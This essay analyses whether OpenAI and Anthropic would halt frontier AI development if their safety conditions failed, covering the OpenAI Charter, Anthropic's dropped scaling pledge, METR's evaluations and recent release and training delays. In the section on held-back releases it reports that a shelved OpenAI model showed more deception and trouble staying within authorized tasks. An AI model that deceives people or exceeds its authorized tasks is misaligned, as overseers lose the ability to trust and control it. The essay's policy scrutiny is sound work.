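Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair without seeing the messages and the rule. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR about a month later, so it evidently doesn't object to METR itself, but it may still want to control what its employees tell evaluators. Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to METR, which would make METR's access less useful.

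### What to ask for

Before accepting "we are more careful", a reader should ask for:

- The name of the rival. Being safer than xAI is no reason to race against OpenAI.
- The particular danger. A company that is good at preventing misuse may be bad at keeping its own agents under control.
- Results from an outside organization that tested both companies' models under the same conditions.
- Details of how the company looks for incidents, including how many records it searched, who noticed each incident first and how long that took.
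- A precaution that cost the company something, such as a lower score, a month of lost work or a postponed release.
- The evaluators' terms, including which periods and systems they can examine, what the company can remove from a report and how long it can delay one.
- An estimate of the risk that remains after all the company's precautions, with reasons, from someone who doesn't depend on the company for money or access.

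## Checking whether the builder would stop if the condition failed

Even the most careful company in the industry could discover that its precautions don't work, and its response would show whether its optimism was really conditional. Suppose two companies both say they will build superintelligence only if they can do it right. That condition constrains only the first company, which has decided what findings would make it stop. The second would carry on whatever it found.

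The answer also affects the risk estimates in the earlier checks. A company that puts its own catastrophe risk at 15% is probably assuming it would hold back a model that looked dangerous. If it wouldn't, its true risk is higher and its safety advantage over rivals is smaller.

Nobody can observe what a company would do in a crisis that hasn't happened, so outsiders can only look at its promises and at how it behaved when keeping them meant giving something up.

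### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published the *OpenAI Charter*, a short statement of principles. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

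A company that cared only about winning would not make this promise. Sutskever's 2017 list was entirely about getting ahead, but the Charter would sometimes require OpenAI to help someone else finish first.

But OpenAI itself decides which projects are careful and how close they are to winning. The clause also applies only when a careful rival is about to win, so it would not require OpenAI to do anything if OpenAI found that its own models were unsafe and no such rival was close.

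OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It could argue that neither is close enough to AGI, or careful enough to deserve its help. Both arguments are harder to make than they were in 2018, since Anthropic has been at or near the front this year and the AI Safety Index graded its precautions slightly above OpenAI's. Still, Anthropic's grade was only a C+, which is a weak reason for OpenAI to stop competing and help, and no outsider can make OpenAI explain why it hasn't invoked the clause.

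OpenAI, which in 2018 treated a careful rival as a reason to stop, had by 2025 made a careless rival a possible reason to relax its own requirements. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce the adjustment.

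### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's best-known promise was about its own models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic turned this into if-then rules. If a model passed a certain level of capability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, regardless of what its rivals did. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

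The pledge did change what Anthropic built. In its announcement of the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier rules led it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. It activated the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for relevant models in May 2025, and considers the burden reasonable. But it had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and those were the levels at which keeping the pledge might have meant stopping.

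Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0, partly because it had trouble measuring how dangerous its models were. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they would help anyone make a weapon. A laboratory trial could give better evidence, but takes so long that more powerful models are available before it ends. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act with it, but found that its own uncertainty made the case for action weak and that politicians had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth.

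A single company may also be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

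Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected to have to choose whether to pause while others went ahead, but it had not yet faced that choice.

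Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a shorter version in *Time* magazine's report on the change, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An invented example shows when Kaplan would be right. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a company's alignment method doesn't work. If it doesn't, building superintelligence with it causes a catastrophe 70% of the time, and if it does, only 1.25% of the time. The overall risk is

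0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 15%.

Now suppose the company can find out in advance whether the method works, and stops if it doesn't. If every rival stops too, the only remaining risk is the 1% from the working method. If a rival carries on with the same faulty method, the risk is still 15%. If the rival is so careless that it would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time, the risk rises to 19%, so stopping makes the world more dangerous.

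Kaplan's argument therefore depends on what the others would do if they learned that a leading company had stopped because its method had failed. Even with the more careless rival, stopping is safer if it has more than about a 22% chance of making everyone else stop. Anthropic's disappointment with its thresholds is some evidence that rivals and governments wouldn't follow. But no frontier company has yet given up a product because of a threshold, which would be much more alarming than announcing that a model may be near one.

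### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
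| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to fit two years of AI progress into one.

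The table leaves out the situation people usually describe when they make the race claim, in which careless rivals are close behind. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and some of its competitors would lack strong safety measures. It has not promised to delay in that situation, however dangerous its own model looks. This follows from its view that stopping alone can do harm. It also means that Anthropic is least restrained by its promise to build AI safely when the race is most dangerous.

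Anthropic would at least have to explain itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it continues partly because rivals are dangerous anyway, it must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board must also approve, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help it keep to its mission. In some cases an outside reviewer must publish an assessment, but under version 3.0 reviewers can criticize a decision but not block it. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust.

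Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company still listed it as current on December 2. This version still includes the statement that Anthropic cannot follow the industry recommendations on its own, as well as an appendix of promises that depend on competitors.

### Whether the pledge was worth keeping

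Mowshowitz treats the removal of the pledge mainly as a matter of trust. The promise was valuable because people could plan around it. Employees could join Anthropic, and legislators could listen to it, believing the company would stop at a known point. If a company withdraws such a promise shortly before it might have to act on it, people have less reason to rely on its next one.

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that Anthropic has repeatedly broken or weakened its commitments. One case fits his complaint well. In 2023 the company promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and nine months later it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. It had dropped the promise before activating ASL-3, so it didn't violate the rules in force at the time, but it still let down anyone who had relied on the original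 promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, defends the revision and thinks the rigid pledges were a mistake. The company's experience supports him on one point, since nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible list of safeguards for the AI agents of 2026. A company bound by an outdated list might spend months meeting its exact wording when other work would reduce the risk more.

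But the old policy contained both a list of safeguards and a promise to wait for them. Anthropic could have replaced the list and kept the promise. In version 3.0, it replaced its specific requirements with a more flexible standard, under which a developer must make a "strong argument" that its systems are safe, but it declined to commit to waiting until it could make that argument. Karnofsky's point about rigidity justifies the new standard, but Anthropic needs its claim about careless rivals to justify dropping the promise.

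There is a case for the company's candor. If Anthropic would never have stopped alone, the old pledge was misleading, and people are better off knowing. Governments can also see more clearly that they can't leave the decision to the companies. But this defense concedes that "we will build it only if we can do so safely" did not accurately describe Anthropic's plans.

### Crossing a threshold without stopping

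The new policy had its first important test in November, over a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had changed the definition of that threshold several times by then. In February, a model would cross it if it could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that definition in April, so that the threshold would be crossed if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubled compared with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI.

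By version 3.4, progress also had to be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The trend had to seem likely to lead to even faster progress, whereas in April it was enough that this was possible. These changes may have made false alarms rarer, but they also show how much control a company has over a threshold it writes itself.

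In a November 10 amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast was the cautious choice, because a speed-up shows in the measurements only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it noticed a past speed-up only after it was over.

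Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to ambitious security research, central records of all its important AI development, more systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It didn't require a pause, and the company can take all of these useful steps while it trains the next model. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

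The evaluator METR had already examined the question from inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

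Readers can't check that judgment. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible precaution in a race, but it means outsiders can learn less about whether a company should stop as the race gets closer.

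### What the companies have held back

Both companies have recently given something up though no law or pledge forced them to. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI in September dropped the planned October release of a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

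OpenAI had a standard, found that a finished model didn't meet it, and gave up a product launch by holding the model back. This is close to what a conditional optimist should want to see. The delay was short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Astra's results on the same tests would be the best evidence that the standard held. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model in its own research, where a runaway acceleration would begin.

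Anthropic's restraint applies to an earlier stage. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei was prepared to delay pretraining further.

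The company made other sacrifices. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

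After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But he adds in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

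The AI Futures Project measured the delay by how much later dangerous AI would arrive. According to Lifland, its model gives a median of only two to three days for the six-week training delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of very rapid progress. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. This is probably because the wait applies to each new model, while the training delay happens only once and research continues during it.

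Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can take away much of a company's lead while giving the world very little extra time. That is one of the best arguments for rules that bind every company. Giving up six weeks is evidence that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice for safety, but it is limited evidence that Anthropic would stop, because stopping would require a far larger sacrifice.

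Even that price is hard to estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their initial price the week before. If investors reward restraint, it costs less than Amodei's comparison suggests, and rivals have more reason to copy it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence either way. The company has had public shareholders only since November, and nobody knows how they would react to a year's delay.

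A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and could be spending the usual time and computing power on the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. The staff transfers also make a fake pause less likely, but a record of how Anthropic used its chips from November to January would be much better evidence. Mowshowitz says that over the longer term Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing even when it hurt the company in the near term, and sometimes hasn't, and that at other times circumstances have left it no choice.

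### "We would stop"

The broadest promise now comes from Amodei's November essay. After writing that he believes people can build AI safely, he adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He sets no threshold, deadline or outside judge. Every commitment in this table leaves the decision to the company that made it, but most are more specific about when they apply.

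| Commitment | What triggers it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | A careful rival close to AGI, for example with a better-than-even chance within two years | None |
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | A model reaches a listed capability without the matching safeguards | Until the safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic's promise when it leads | A highly capable model and a clear lead | Until it can show safety or loses the lead |
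| Anthropic's training delay | Alignment and security below a higher standard | January, with a possible extension |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | 14 days |
| "We would stop" | A belief that safe AI is impossible | None |

Taken literally, the promise applies only if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible. A company that saw a 5% chance of building it safely would still think it possible, so it could continue without breaking the promise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15% to 25%, and interprets his position as a refusal to stop alone unless doom is inevitable. If the commenter is right, Anthropic has continued even though Amodei thinks the risk is that high.

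The commenter thinks this is rational if a rival would be more dangerous. This is the race claim again, and it explains why Amodei's promise is so narrow. If nobody can build AI safely, Anthropic has no safety advantage to offer and no reason to race. But as long as it thinks it is somewhat safer than its rivals, by the same reasoning it should continue, however high its own risk.

Amodei also doesn't say how soon safe AI has to be possible. If Lifland is right that alignment needs many years of slower progress, people could build superintelligence safely by going slower and finishing in 2045, but not at the present speed. Anthropic could keep believing that safe AI is possible and keep building, even though the condition had failed for the systems it was about to train. This may be the most likely way for the condition to fail, and Amodei's promise doesn't cover it.

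The company would find it hard to conclude that people will never align a superintelligence, even if that were true. No experiment can show it, because after each failure someone can propose another method. Employees who lose hope are also likely to leave, so those left to decide will tend to be optimists. To stop, they would have to give up their careers and shares because of an uncertain argument.

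None of this makes the promise insincere, and Amodei was not obliged to make it. But people who want to rely on it need something they can check. Anthropic could publish the highest catastrophe risk it would accept from its next model, and describe the results that would push its estimate above that figure. Its embedded evaluators could report publicly whether those results had appeared. If Anthropic isn't willing to stop alone, it could name the rivals that would have to stop too and offer to stop with them on a set date.

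Anthropic can soon be more specific. It plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In the same month, it has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin the delayed training. If it publishes the standard it used for that decision and the evidence that the standard was met, outsiders will be able to judge whether a worse result would have made it wait.
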